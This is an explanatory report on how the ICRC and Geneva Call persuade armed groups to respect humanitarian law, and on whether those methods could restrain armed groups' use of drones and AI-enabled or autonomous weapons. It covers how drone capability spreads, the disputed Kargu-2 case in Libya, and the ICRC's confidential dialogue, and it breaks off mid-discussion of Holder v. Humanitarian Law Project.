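# How humanitarian bodies win compliance from armed groups, and whether the same methods could govern AI-enabled weapons

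## Armed groups, the law that binds them and the weapons in question

An armed group is an organised group that is not a state and can use armed force. Rebel movements, separatist armies and local militias can all qualify. According to Droege's *Addressing Modern-Day Armed Conflicts*, most of the world's armed conflicts are "non-international", meaning that at least one side is not a state.

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars are fought and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. States wrote it, mostly with wars between states in mind. Lawyers now widely accept that it binds armed groups too, but the groups often break it or play down their obligations (Bagheri, 2026, *Binding the unbound*). Humanitarian organisations therefore try to change the groups' conduct by talking to commanders, training fighters and asking leaders to sign pledges. Whether such methods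 could restrain AI-enabled weapons depends on who these groups are, what the law already requires of them and which weapons are at issue.

### When a group becomes a party to a conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL) binds an armed group as a group only once it is a party to an armed conflict. No central authority decides when that has happened, so the parties have to judge for themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, also classifies the situation itself and generally tells the parties its conclusion.

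The test for a non-international armed conflict comes from the case of Duško Tadić. In 1995 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in that case that such a conflict exists where there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Later judgments took this to require that the groups be organised and that the violence reach a certain intensity. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) gives the indicators for both conditions.

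Organisation matters because a party has to be able to make its own members obey the law. The indicators include a command structure with disciplinary rules, a headquarters, control of territory, access to weapons and recruits, and the ability to speak with one voice, for instance when negotiating a ceasefire. A group need not show all of them, and no single one is decisive. For intensity, lawyers look at the number and length of clashes, the weapons and munitions used, the casualties and destruction, and how many civilians have fled. There is no minimum duration, but a single attack is very unlikely to be enough. (Between two states the bar is far lower, and a minor skirmish can start an armed conflict.)

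The group's motives are irrelevant. *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025) reports that the ICRC was following more than 380 armed groups that year and classed just over 130 of them as parties to a conflict.

Alliances complicate the test because several groups may fight the same government, each too rarely to meet the intensity condition alone. The ICRC adds their violence together if they coordinate, for example through joint operations or common rules of engagement, but a shared ideology is not enough. Fortin (2026), in *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it*, is not convinced that this is good for civilians. Her doubt is fair, since IHL gives a government more room to use lethal force than human rights law does. She also points to a short passage in the 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, where the ICRC confirms that a private company can be a party to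 a conflict if it meets the same criteria as any other organised group. She calls the addition hugely significant, and gives military AI as an example of how businesses are gaining influence over armed conflict.

### What the law then requires

The basic rules are in Common Article 3, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It binds "each Party to the conflict", including armed groups. Each party must treat humanely anyone who is not taking part in the fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or are wounded, sick or detained. The article forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking, humiliating treatment and sentences passed without a proper court. The parties must also care for the wounded and sick. The article allows an impartial humanitarian body such as the ICRC to offer its services, and encourages the parties to bring more of the Conventions into force by special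 agreement.

Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty, adds more detailed rules on matters such as detention, criminal trials and children's education, but it covers fewer wars. The fighting must take place in a state that has joined the Protocol and involve that state's forces, so a war between two armed groups is not covered. The armed group fighting the state must also have a responsible command and hold enough territory to mount sustained operations and carry out the Protocol's rules. The ICRC had hoped the Protocol would have the same scope as Common Article 3, but according to Pejic, states narrowed it because they were concerned about their sovereignty.

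Customary law fills much of the gap. It arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, and it applies in every non-international armed conflict. It is the most important of the three bodies of law for weapons, because Common Article 3 contains little about choosing targets.

### Why rules made by states bind a group

A commander may reasonably ask why a rule his movement never accepted should apply to it. *The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups* (Kleffner, 2011) examines five answers and finds weaknesses in all of them.

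Many lawyers argue that a state can legislate for everyone under its jurisdiction, so a treaty it accepts also binds those who later take up arms against it. This puts both sides under the same rules, but it is the argument rebels are least likely to accept, because it rests on the authority of the government they are fighting. In the 1960s, the National Liberation Front in Vietnam declared itself "not bound by the international treaties to which others beside itself subscribed".

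Another argument is that the law must bind each fighter, and through them the group, because courts punish fighters for war crimes. Kleffner objects that some duties make no sense for one person, since only the group as a whole can set up a fair court or run a decent prison.

A third approach bases a group's obligations on what the group does. If it governs territory or claims to represent the country, it takes on a government's obligations. This can appeal to movements that want foreign recognition. It is of little use with groups that govern nobody, or that profit from disorder and have no wish to rule.

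The UN's commission of inquiry on Darfur took a different view in 2005. It held that insurgents with enough organisation, stability and territory have a limited legal personality of their own, and that customary law binds them directly. Kleffner finds this reasoning circular, because it derives the group's legal personality from its obligations and its obligations from its legal personality. The argument also doesn't explain why treaties would bind the group.

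The remaining theory is that armed groups are bound by consent. Groups do accept rules, in agreements with governments and in public pledges, and the Darfur commission relied on this as well. As a legal theory, consent has an obvious weakness, since a group that refuses a treaty rule would not be bound by it. It can also be hard to tell who has the authority to accept a rule for a divided movement. But for an organisation trying to influence a war in progress, consent is probably the most useful of the five theories. Kleffner reasons that leaders who have adopted a rule as their own find it harder to disown, and outsiders can hold them to it. He expects criminal tribunals to prefer the argument based on the state's power to legislate, and advises humanitarian organisations to rely on a group's governing role, its legal personality and its consent. Seven years later, Annyssa Bellal and Ezequiel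 Heffes still described the legal basis as uncertain in *‘Yes, I do’* (2018).

### Why armed groups stay outside arms control

Arms control treaties are agreements between states. Armed groups have no part in writing them, cannot sign or ratify them, and have no vote on amendments. Some weapons treaties still contain rules meant for every side in a civil war, including armed groups. For example, the amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires parties to a conflict to record where they lay mines.

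Timing is a further difficulty. States that join treaties on landmines or cluster munitions give up their stockpiles in peacetime as well as in war. An armed group's duties under IHL mostly begin with the armed conflict, and by then the group may already have bought or built the weapons it wants.

The exclusion of groups has one narrow exception. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international conflicts, allows a movement fighting colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime to accept the rules by formal declaration. States have not extended that option to armed groups in general.

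Governments have long been reluctant because they fear that any legal dealing with rebels will make the rebels look legitimate. To get Common Article 3 adopted, its drafters added a sentence saying that applying the article does not change either side's legal status. States put a similar assurance into the CCW when they extended it to civil wars in 2001. A government can therefore still prosecute rebels simply for taking up arms, even those who obeyed every rule of war, which removes one reason to obey. Kleffner thinks the fear confuses having duties under international law with being legitimate, since even a state that abuses its own population keeps its legal personality. Governments have not been much reassured. Some are suspicious of any contact with armed groups, as the ICRC acknowledges in *Why the ICRC talks to armed groups*, and counter-terrorism laws often make no exception for humanitarian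 work.

### Criminal organisations, proxies and volunteer networks

The term "armed group" can easily take in people whose legal position is quite different.

A criminal organisation can become a party to an armed conflict, whatever its motive. A drug cartel that has a command structure and fights an army at sufficient intensity has the same obligations under IHL as a revolutionary movement. Below that threshold, domestic criminal law and human rights law govern the violence, and Common Article 3 does not apply.

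A state proxy's legal status depends on how much control the foreign state has over it. The state has what lawyers call overall control if, besides supplying weapons and money, it coordinates the group's military activity or helps plan it in general terms. Weapons and money alone do not change the group's status. Under overall control, the group counts as an organ of the foreign state, and its war against another government becomes an international armed conflict, which has a much fuller set of rules. A militia that a state incorporates into its own army by law likewise counts as part of that state's forces for this purpose.

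Loose networks of volunteers, such as civilian hackers who attack an enemy's banks or railways from home, usually lack the command structure that would make them a party to the conflict. Their members are civilians, but the law still binds them. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D’Cunha and colleagues, 2025) describes the obligations of both these civilians and states. The principle that civilians have obligations predates computers, and in 1945 a British military court at Essen convicted German civilians for their part in the lynching of captured airmen. Although the law binds a network's members, the network often has no leader whose order to stop would be obeyed.

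### Two organisations that persuade

The ICRC gets its mandate from the states that joined the Geneva Conventions. It has a right to visit prisoners of war in wars between states, but in non-international conflicts it has only the right to offer its services, which a party may decline. It works mainly through confidential dialogue, raising alleged violations with the party responsible instead of publishing them. It also sends the parties written reminders of the law, trains fighters and visits detainees.

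Geneva Call is a Swiss non-governmental organisation, founded in 2000 by people from the campaign to ban landmines. It works with armed groups and with authorities that govern territory but are not recognised governments. According to Geneva Call's *About us*, it encourages them to sign deeds of commitment, which are standard public pledges on a subject such as mines or the protection of children, or to issue unilateral declarations in their own words. A group that signs a deed also agrees to monitoring, and Geneva Call can send a mission to investigate an alleged breach.

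Neither the ICRC nor Geneva Call enforces the law. Enforcement means being able to impose a penalty whether or not the violator agrees, as a criminal court does with a prison sentence or the UN Security Council does with sanctions. The two organisations cannot arrest a commander or freeze his money, but they can explain what the law requires, appeal to his interests and beliefs, and remind him of what he has signed. Geneva Call's pledges are public, so breaking one may damage a group's reputation. How much that matters depends on whether the group cares what outsiders think.

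### One drone strike and three principles

Suppose a fighter is watching a road through the camera of a small drone carrying an explosive charge. A lorry stops beside a market. The fighter believes the lorry is taking ammunition to government troops, and he can crash the drone into it.

Distinction is the rule that parties may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. An ordinary lorry is a civilian object, but it can become a military objective while it carries ammunition to troops, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Once it has unloaded and driven off, it is normally a civilian object again. A fighter who is unsure what a lorry is carrying has to judge whether the signs are strong enough to justify an attack.

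Even if they are, there are people in the market. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The fighter must count the harm he can foresee, including harm from the ammunition exploding. The law gives no formula for the comparison and judges it by what he could have known before the attack.

Precaution requires him to do everything feasible to check the target and keep civilian harm low. Here that might mean waiting until the lorry has left the market. He must also call off the strike if he sees that he was wrong. Cheap drones make this difficult. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones warn that a low-resolution camera may not show an operator whether a target is lawful or who is standing near it. The rules are still the same as for a missile fired from a helicopter, and both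 the operator and his commanders are responsible for the result.

### Three ways of carrying out the same strike

So far the drone has been a remotely piloted weapon. A person found the lorry, chose it and steered the drone into it.

With AI-assisted targeting, software searches the video, marks the lorry as a probable military vehicle and perhaps recommends attacking it, but a person still decides whether to attack and makes the legal judgement, however little time he spends on it. Software can also take over after the fighter has picked out the lorry on his screen. The drone then follows the lorry and steers itself for the last few hundred metres. This "locking on" does not make the drone an autonomous weapon system under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, because a person chose the target.

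An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. In this version, the fighter sends the drone to patrol the road and leaves. The drone carries a target profile, which is a general description such as the shape and heat of a type of vehicle, and strikes when its sensors find a match. The fighter does not know which lorry will trigger the strike, when it will happen, or who will be nearby.

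This definition does not depend on AI. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because they too are triggered by whatever comes along, and it also counts some missile-defence guns and loitering munitions as autonomous. "AI-enabled weapon" is a broader term that covers autonomous weapon systems as well as weapons and tools in which AI finds, tracks or recommends targets but a person decides whether to attack.

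The three principles apply to all these versions, but a fighter using an autonomous weapon system has to apply them before launch. In the ICRC's reading, he must be satisfied that every strike the drone could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is close to impossible when the targets are trucks. The ICRC gives the example of a system meant to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which may just as easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Tanks and warships are easier because they are military objectives by nature and remain so. People are the hardest case because a fighter can surrender or be wounded within seconds, and a sensor may register much the same movement whether a man is laying down his rifle or raising it.

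For these reasons the ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapon systems that target people directly, or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians and under human supervision. State armed forces already follow much of this in practice, using most such systems against missiles, radars or warships, with an operator who can step in. Armies used landmines, which are also autonomous weapons, with far less restraint, and armed groups have been making promises about landmines for longer than about any other autonomous weapon.

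## Drones and autonomous targeting in the hands of armed groups

About 90% of the more than 380 armed groups in the ICRC's 2025 survey used weapons such as rifles, machine guns and improvised bombs, Bamber-Zryd reports, and roughly a third had tanks or other combat vehicles. Only 12%, or about 46 groups, used aerial weapons such as drones.

### Why the counts differ

Other estimates are higher. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, a policy brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies (Clausen, 2024), puts the number of non-state actors with drones at more than 65.

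Possession is a looser test than use as a weapon. A group that owns one camera drone and uses it only for filming would meet Clausen's test, but it should not appear among the ICRC's 46. The two lists probably also cover different kinds of groups. The ICRC asks its delegations about groups whose violence causes humanitarian concern in the places where they work. Clausen's figure of 65 seems to cover a wider range. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), by the UN's counter-terrorism office (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in wars, gives the same figure for criminal, insurgent and terrorist organisations with armed or unarmed drones. A note credits it to research by Chávez and Swed from 2021. Clausen probably drew on the same research, in which case her figure was about three years old when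 she published it.

Researchers who count attackers get even larger totals. The Institute for Economics and Peace found that the number of groups with at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which logs violent incidents worldwide, had counted 469 by December 2025. That total, from its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), includes every insurgent group, militia, gang and cartel that had attacked with a drone at least once in five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. That is more groups in total than the ICRC follows, so ACLED must be counting many small bands that the ICRC leaves out or treats as parts of larger groups. Myanmar, where many small resistance groups fly cheap drones against the army, probably explains some of the difference.

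The ICRC's figure is the most useful of these for a humanitarian body deciding whom to talk to, because it covers groups that ICRC staff already follow. It is probably too low, since delegations can only report the drones they hear about and the survey predates much of the recent growth.

Counts of attacks vary just as much. The Guardian reports that ACLED recorded 149 drone attacks in Colombia in 2025, while the country's defence ministry recorded 333.

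### Users in the Sahel, Nigeria, Yemen and Mexico

Drone attacks by JNIM (Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, began in September 2023, when one of its drones dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali. Neither exploded. Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues report in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (2026) that ACLED had recorded 187 drone attacks by the group by mid-November 2026. JNIM has mostly dropped explosives from above, but in 2026 it made more use of drones that crash into the target. Jets and helicopters once gave the armies of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger control of the air, but drones costing a few hundred dollars have ended that control.

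The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, counted more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel between September 2023 and June 2025, 82% of them in the last four months. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) lists among them a JNIM attack on a Malian base at Boulikessi that killed more than 100 soldiers.

Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which fights mainly in north-eastern Nigeria, has moved more slowly. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, traces its surveillance flights to about 2020. ISWAP carried out its first armed drone attack in December 2024, when it sent four drones carrying grenades against military positions. ACLED has recorded 15 drone attacks by the group since 2024. An earlier ACLED figure of 16 "drone incidents", which appeared in The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026), included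 surveillance flights, and only ten were attacks. So far ISWAP has used drones to support its ground assaults rather than replace them. In late October 2025 it used armed drones while attacking four Nigerian positions at once. It killed five soldiers and burned a base, but lost 50 of its own fighters.

The Houthis in Yemen are much better equipped. They govern the capital, have Iranian support and fly long-range military drones. UN experts reported in 2019 that the Houthis were using drones for reconnaissance and as loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target. In January 2022 the Houthis claimed responsibility for a drone and missile attack on Abu Dhabi's airport, more than a thousand kilometres from their territory.

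Using open sources, Haugstvedt (2024) identified 1,122 armed drone attacks by violent non-state actors in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, in places as far apart as Ecuador and Myanmar. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues report in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (2025) that more than 90% of non-state drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa.

Counts of drone attacks by Mexico's cartels differ widely between sources. The defence ministry reported 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023, according to *Illicit Innovation*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha documented only 221 incidents from 2021 to 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), fewer than the ministry reported for 2022 alone. The centre presumably counted only attacks that it could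 document, while the ministry has reports from its own soldiers. Some of the steep rise in the ministry's figures may also come from better reporting.

Armed-drone use is increasing. ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America since 2018, and KEYT reports that more than 72% of them took place between January 2025 and August 2026. Appeals to international humanitarian law cannot address this violence where it falls short of armed conflict.

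### How much of this involves AI

Public evidence suggests that armed groups make very little use of autonomous targeting. The typical armed drone in Mali or Mexico is a small commercial model. Its pilot watches through the camera and either steers it into the target or releases a bomb manually. The Houthis' long-range drones can fly without a pilot to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Their flight is automated, but a person chose the target and the drone does not search for one.

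Armed groups have a reason to want drones that don't rely on a remote pilot. A remotely piloted drone usually depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Belkis Wille of Human Rights Watch explains in Swissinfo's *Warfare rewired* that some armed forces therefore want drones that need no link after launch. Stewart, an ICRC adviser on new technologies of warfare, writes that some militaries are already experimenting with such weapons.

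But steering drones through an optical fibre is a simpler answer to jamming. Dass reports that the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, has drones of this kind. A jammer has much less effect on a cable, so the pilot can keep steering until impact. A group with such drones therefore has less need of AI.

Automatic tracking of a target the pilot has already chosen would be the obvious next step, because the link is most likely to fail in the last few seconds. Drones with this function are already in use on the Ukrainian front, but there is little evidence that armed groups have it. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a video from Mali in which a drone "locks on to a Russian military vehicle" and dives. They are describing the footage, which a skilled pilot could also produce without automatic tracking. The FLA says Ukrainians trained its drone team, so it could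 plausibly have acquired tracking software too, but its spokesman would not say what types of drone it uses.

The record on drones that select their own targets consists mostly of warnings. The AI-generated key points above Solano's article state that terrorist groups increasingly use autonomous drones that fly without an operator, but they name no group or attack, so the claim is too weak to rely on. When UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research consulted governments in 2022 and 2023, officials worried that the technology was heading toward AI-assisted targeting, and they put swarm attacks among the uses they had seen least. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, studied how military capability spreads from war zones and concluded that human skill has spread so far but AI knowledge has not.

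The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because a case would be hard to confirm. Groups choose which videos to publish, and a clip of a strike seldom shows whether a person or a program was steering at the end. Wreckage may contain a processor, but finding one does not prove what it was doing. The counts of groups and attacks above do not separate piloted drones from other kinds. Swissinfo quotes a 2024 ICRC warning that "just a software update or a change in military doctrine" could turn today's drones into autonomous weapons. After such a change, the drone might look the same from the ground.

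### The disputed case in Libya

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack in a civil war comes from Libya. In 2019 and 2020 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east, tried to take Tripoli from the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey sent the government drones despite a UN arms embargo.

In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that combat drones and loitering munitions had hunted down Haftar's men as they retreated a year earlier. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It said such weapons needed no data link to an operator once programmed, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

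The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or explain how it knew that the weapon had been working autonomously and not under a pilot's control. Some news outlets still reported that a drone had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's ability to recognise images, but its chief executive later said that it could not attack until an operator pressed a button. The drone may well have an autonomous mode that nobody used that day. Without data from the weapon or testimony from its operators, it will probably remain unclear whether it was working autonomously.

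Even on the boldest reading, this was not a clear case of use by an armed group. The drones supported a recognised government against an armed group, though in practice much of the government's strength lay in militias with their own commanders. Libya is therefore better evidence of how an advanced weapon can reach militias like these, through a foreign state that takes sides, than of what armed groups can do by themselves.

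### How the capability spreads

Chávez and Swed compared 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 to find out which took up drones. Sponsorship by Iran was a significant factor, but ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor. Anyone hoping to slow the spread needs to know how a group gets its drones, because governments, manufacturers and allied militias respond to different pressures.

State sponsors are in principle the easiest suppliers to influence, because a state has treaty obligations and controls its own exports, and other governments can protest or impose sanctions. In 2017 the UN Security Council called on all states to cut off the supply of weapons, including drones, to terrorists. But sponsors often deny their role. The FLA's spokesman says that Ukrainians gave the group a 30-day drone course outside Mali in 2023. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026)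 relays a CNN report that about fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with the group in September 2026, one of whom said he coordinated its operations remotely. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took part directly in its operations, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects the charge that it supports illegal armed groups. Outsiders have little leverage over help that a government will not admit to giving. The foreign backing of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces raises the same problem.

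States also supply armed groups without meaning to. ISWAP and the Somali group al-Shabaab have captured drones from government forces, according to Dass. Governments seldom mentioned such losses to UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research, perhaps because they were reluctant to report their own failures.

Commercial purchase was among the routes that governments reported most often, along with smuggling and illicit manufacture. In a commercial purchase the supplier is a company, which can build limits into its products. DJI, the Chinese firm that dominates the consumer market, long used geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of restricted areas. The Lowy Institute's *Extremists are weaponising drones and governments need to adapt fast* reports that in November 2025 DJI announced it would remove some of these limits. Governments could press such a firm to restore them, but they would have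 less success with the resellers and smugglers who get drones from the manufacturer to the fighters. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish where the groups in Mali got their drones. Makers of general-purpose parts are even harder to involve, since most of their customers have nothing to do with war.

Once software has been released openly, there is almost nobody left to influence, because neither its author nor the website that hosted it can delete the copies people have downloaded. Analysts cited by the Lowy Institute warn that open design files and AI-assisted navigation are making armed drones easier to acquire. Open release is probably the most important route for AI to reach armed groups, since many already have drones with cameras and much of what they lack is software. Kempkey and colleagues are uncertain when armed groups will acquire that software, but they expect that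 openly released AI models could be one source.

Skilled people also spread knowledge that is just as hard to take back. UN experts reported that 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad basin in late 2024 to help with drones, around the time of ISWAP's first armed drone attack. Returning fighters may also bring drone skills home. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated claims that men linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. The claims remain unproven, and Kempkey and colleagues point out that drone attacks in Mexico were already rising before the claims surfaced.

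In Mali, Hussein Ghulam, a colonel with links to the FLA's drone operations, defected to JNIM in mid-2024. Dass thinks he probably improved JNIM's drone capability, because the group's activity increased after he arrived. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine whether JNIM had benefited from the FLA's training. If it did, skills that Ukrainians taught the FLA's separatists for use against Russian forces reached an al-Qaeda affiliate. No manufacturer or export authority had any say in that transfer, and only the armed groups' commanders might have prevented it.

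## The Red Cross's confidential dialogue with armed groups

When ICRC delegates raise a violation with a commander in private, they hope he will correct his men. In 1981 the ICRC published guidelines for this work, partly so that governments and armed groups would know what to expect. *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) contains the revised guidelines.

### From first contact to private report

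Before meeting an armed group, delegates try to learn how centralised it is, what territory it holds and whether it punishes members who break the law. The answers can differ within one movement. Mack (2008), in *Increasing respect for international humanitarian law in non-international armed conflicts*, warns that a military wing may accept the law while the political leaders deny that it applies, or the reverse.

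Delegates also need to know what the group wants, because they have to explain why obeying the law would serve its interests. But some groups fight to drive out a population or seize a region's wealth, and breaking the law is how they try to win. Mack expects these groups to have no will to comply.

The ICRC's first formal step is usually to send both the government and the armed group a written reminder of the law. If it cannot reach a group, it may issue a press release instead. It prefers to issue the reminder when a conflict breaks out, because a rule is much harder to invoke for the first time after someone has broken it.

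Some groups answer that they do not accept a law made by states. Delegates then need other arguments, and they can draw some from Islamic law, which has its own rules of war. Bamber-Zryd estimates that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest, and that about 43% of them live under groups that take Islam as a reference point.

ICRC delegates travel without armed protection, so before they set out they need a promise that nobody will attack them. Several groups may operate along one road, and the ICRC has to talk to all of them. Groups also split and disappear, so a guarantee from last year may no longer hold.

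Once delegates have access, they can collect allegations. If a drone hit a lorry beside a market and killed eleven shoppers, delegates would talk to survivors, relatives and medical staff, and try to visit the site. In a prison, they ask to speak to detainees in private. The ICRC can also take up complaints from others, such as human rights organisations, if its own delegates have recorded the violation or reliable sources establish it.

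The delegates then take the case to the people responsible. After the market strike, these might be the head of the drone unit or whoever approves his targets. The delegates would describe what happened, explain the duty to take precautions and perhaps recommend that pilots wait until a vehicle has left a crowd before striking it. They would also urge the group to punish anyone who broke the law. The ICRC's guidelines cover weapons and methods of fighting as well as the treatment of prisoners, so a delegate could raise a drone's targeting software in the same way.

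The group must keep any written report confidential too. It may not publish even excerpts, so that it cannot quote only the flattering passages.

After that, the delegates go back, check whether anything has changed and offer training. A written commitment helps because the delegates can hold a leader to what he signed. In the Philippines, for example, the ICRC based its private appeals on a 1998 agreement between the government and the National Democratic Front, a communist rebel movement.

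### When the ICRC speaks out

If private talks fail, the ICRC can approach a foreign government, a regional organisation or an individual with influence over the commander. It may share what it knows with them only as far as strictly necessary, and only if it trusts them to keep it confidential. The ICRC noted in its July 2026 answers on confidentiality that states that support a party with money or weapons are often in the best position to influence it. With the Houthis, privately approaching Iran might achieve more than another meeting in Sana'a.

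The ICRC can also say publicly that its dialogue with a party is going badly, partly so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval. It may mention the violations in general terms, but it does not give details, assess them legally or reveal what it recommended.

The ICRC condemns violations publicly only as a last resort, when four conditions all hold. The violations must be major, and repeated or likely to recur. Delegates must have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources must establish them. Private talks and any approaches to third parties must have failed to stop them. Publicity must be in the interest of the people affected. The ICRC repeated these conditions in its 2026 answers. According to ICRC (2013), less serious violations remain a matter for private talks, but in exceptional cases the organization may denounce major violations even with no hope of a result.

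The last of the four conditions leaves the most room for judgement, and the ICRC has judged badly before. In October 1942, when it knew that Germany was deporting and killing Jews, its governing committee decided against a public appeal, partly because it feared for its work with prisoners of war. The ICRC has since called its response to the Holocaust the greatest failure in its history. Germany was a state, but a delegate faces the same choice between speaking publicly and protecting access to prisoners when an armed group controls the road to a prison. The 2005 guidelines do recognise that the ICRC has a greater responsibility when it witnesses grave events that the public does not know about.

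### What confidentiality buys and what it costs

A commander who admits that his men killed prisoners could embarrass his movement if the admission reached a newspaper, or help convict himself if it reached a prosecutor. He is more likely to talk frankly, and to let Red Cross delegates into his prisons, if he expects neither to happen.

Courts have strengthened that expectation. In 1999 prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wanted a former ICRC employee to testify in the case of Simić and others. The judges held that the Geneva Conventions and customary law both gave the ICRC a right to keep its information out of court. The International Criminal Court later wrote the same protection into its rules. Its judges may consult the ICRC when the information is very important to a case, but they cannot compel it to disclose anything. No other organisation has this privilege at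 the court, and by April 2015, 103 countries had granted the ICRC privileges and immunities under their own law (ICRC, 2016).

Prosecutors cannot use the ICRC as a witness, but this does not give a commander immunity. They can still use the same facts if they obtain them independently, for instance from a survivor.

Confidentiality also protects the delegates. An armed group that suspected them of gathering evidence for a court, or intelligence for the government, would have a reason to keep them out or harm them.

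Confidentiality could matter even more for weapons than for prisons. A delegate may need to know how a drone chooses its targets before he can judge whether an attack was lawful, but no group will explain this if the answer might reach its enemy. But if the ICRC learned that a group had begun to use an autonomous weapon system, it would normally raise the matter only with that group, so governments and researchers might go on believing that no such case existed.

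Because the dialogue is confidential, the public record is thin. Under the rules in force in 2012, the ICRC opened its general files after 40 years and files with personal information after 60. Until then, outsiders cannot check whether it raised a particular killing, what the commander replied or whether the ICRC was right to believe him, and a survivor of the market strike might never learn that anyone had complained.

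### How many groups the ICRC reaches

The ICRC's yearly survey of its delegations also covers their relations with armed groups. In what appears to be the latest edition, from October 2025, Bamber-Zryd reports that the ICRC had contact with 64% of the groups it follows. It had an operational dialogue, mainly about access and security, with 60%, held teaching sessions with 29%, and raised specific concerns about the protection of people with 28%.

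The last figure is the most relevant to compliance. The ICRC raised such concerns with fewer than half of the groups it was in contact with. Some of the others may have given it no reason to, but much of the dialogue is evidently about getting staff and supplies through safely.

The ICRC has contact with 82% of groups that are parties to an armed conflict and 54% of other groups. It gives the parties priority because the law binds them and they tend to do the most harm. They are also easier to deal with because they usually have firmer control of territory. In a news release the following month, the ICRC said it had contact with "around three-quarters" of groups. The survey's figure of 64% is more reliable because it matches the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of groups of each kind.

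In 2024 the ICRC was in contact with about 60% of the armed groups on its list. That share rose in 2025, but the ICRC's figures imply that the number of groups it was in contact with fell from about 270 to about 245. The list shrank from more than 450 groups to just over 380, partly because the ICRC refined its methods and partly because it had less capacity. In 2022 it listed 524 groups and had contact with two-thirds of them, or about 350.

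The ICRC has the most success with groups that have deep roots in their communities, or that have fully controlled territory for at least four years. A small band with a few commercial drones and no settled base is probably harder to reach than the Houthis. The published results do not show how many groups with armed drones the ICRC is in contact with.

### Security, money and governments

The ICRC also asked its delegations what hinders them. One group can appear in several rows of the table.

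| Obstacle | Makes engagement impossible (% of groups) | Restricts it (% of groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 13 | 41 |
| Limited money and staff, competing priorities | 6 | 42 |
| Restrictions by states | 9 | 33 |
| Terrorist listing by the state where the group operates | 6 | 12 |
| Reluctance of the group | 2 | 25 |

Bamber-Zryd concludes that armed groups are generally willing to talk, and that donors and governments are wrong to cite reluctance as a reason not to try. The 2% figure supports him, but reluctance also restricts engagement with another 25% of groups, so it hinders the ICRC more often than domestic terrorist listing does. Some reluctance may also be recorded as a security problem. A delegation might well classify a threat to kidnap delegates that way, even though a group that makes such a threat is hardly willing to talk. Even so, reluctance is plainly not the main barrier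 to engagement.

Money has become a bigger problem since the survey. In November 2025 the ICRC announced that it would reduce its 2026 budget by 17%, to 1.8 billion Swiss francs, and cut about 2,900 jobs. It will probably have to stop meeting some armed groups or meet them less often. This would be a serious loss because the method depends on years of acquaintance, and a new delegate may have to start again with a commander who has learned to distrust visitors.

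Governments can refuse access to an area or deny that an armed conflict exists there. The Daily Monitor's *ICRC Grapples with Neutrality Challenges in New Report* (2026) mentions that the ICRC was expelled from Ethiopia's Ogaden region after the government accused it in 2007 of helping separatist rebels. A government can therefore end the dialogue even when the armed group wants it to continue.

### When talking may be a crime

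Humanitarian workers can also face prosecution under counter-terrorism law. The best-known case is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2010.

US law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign organisation that the government has listed as terrorist. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. Support includes money, weapons, services, expert advice and training. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American non-profit, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to use international law to settle disputes peacefully, and to petition the United Nations. It argued that banning this teaching violated its freedom of speech.

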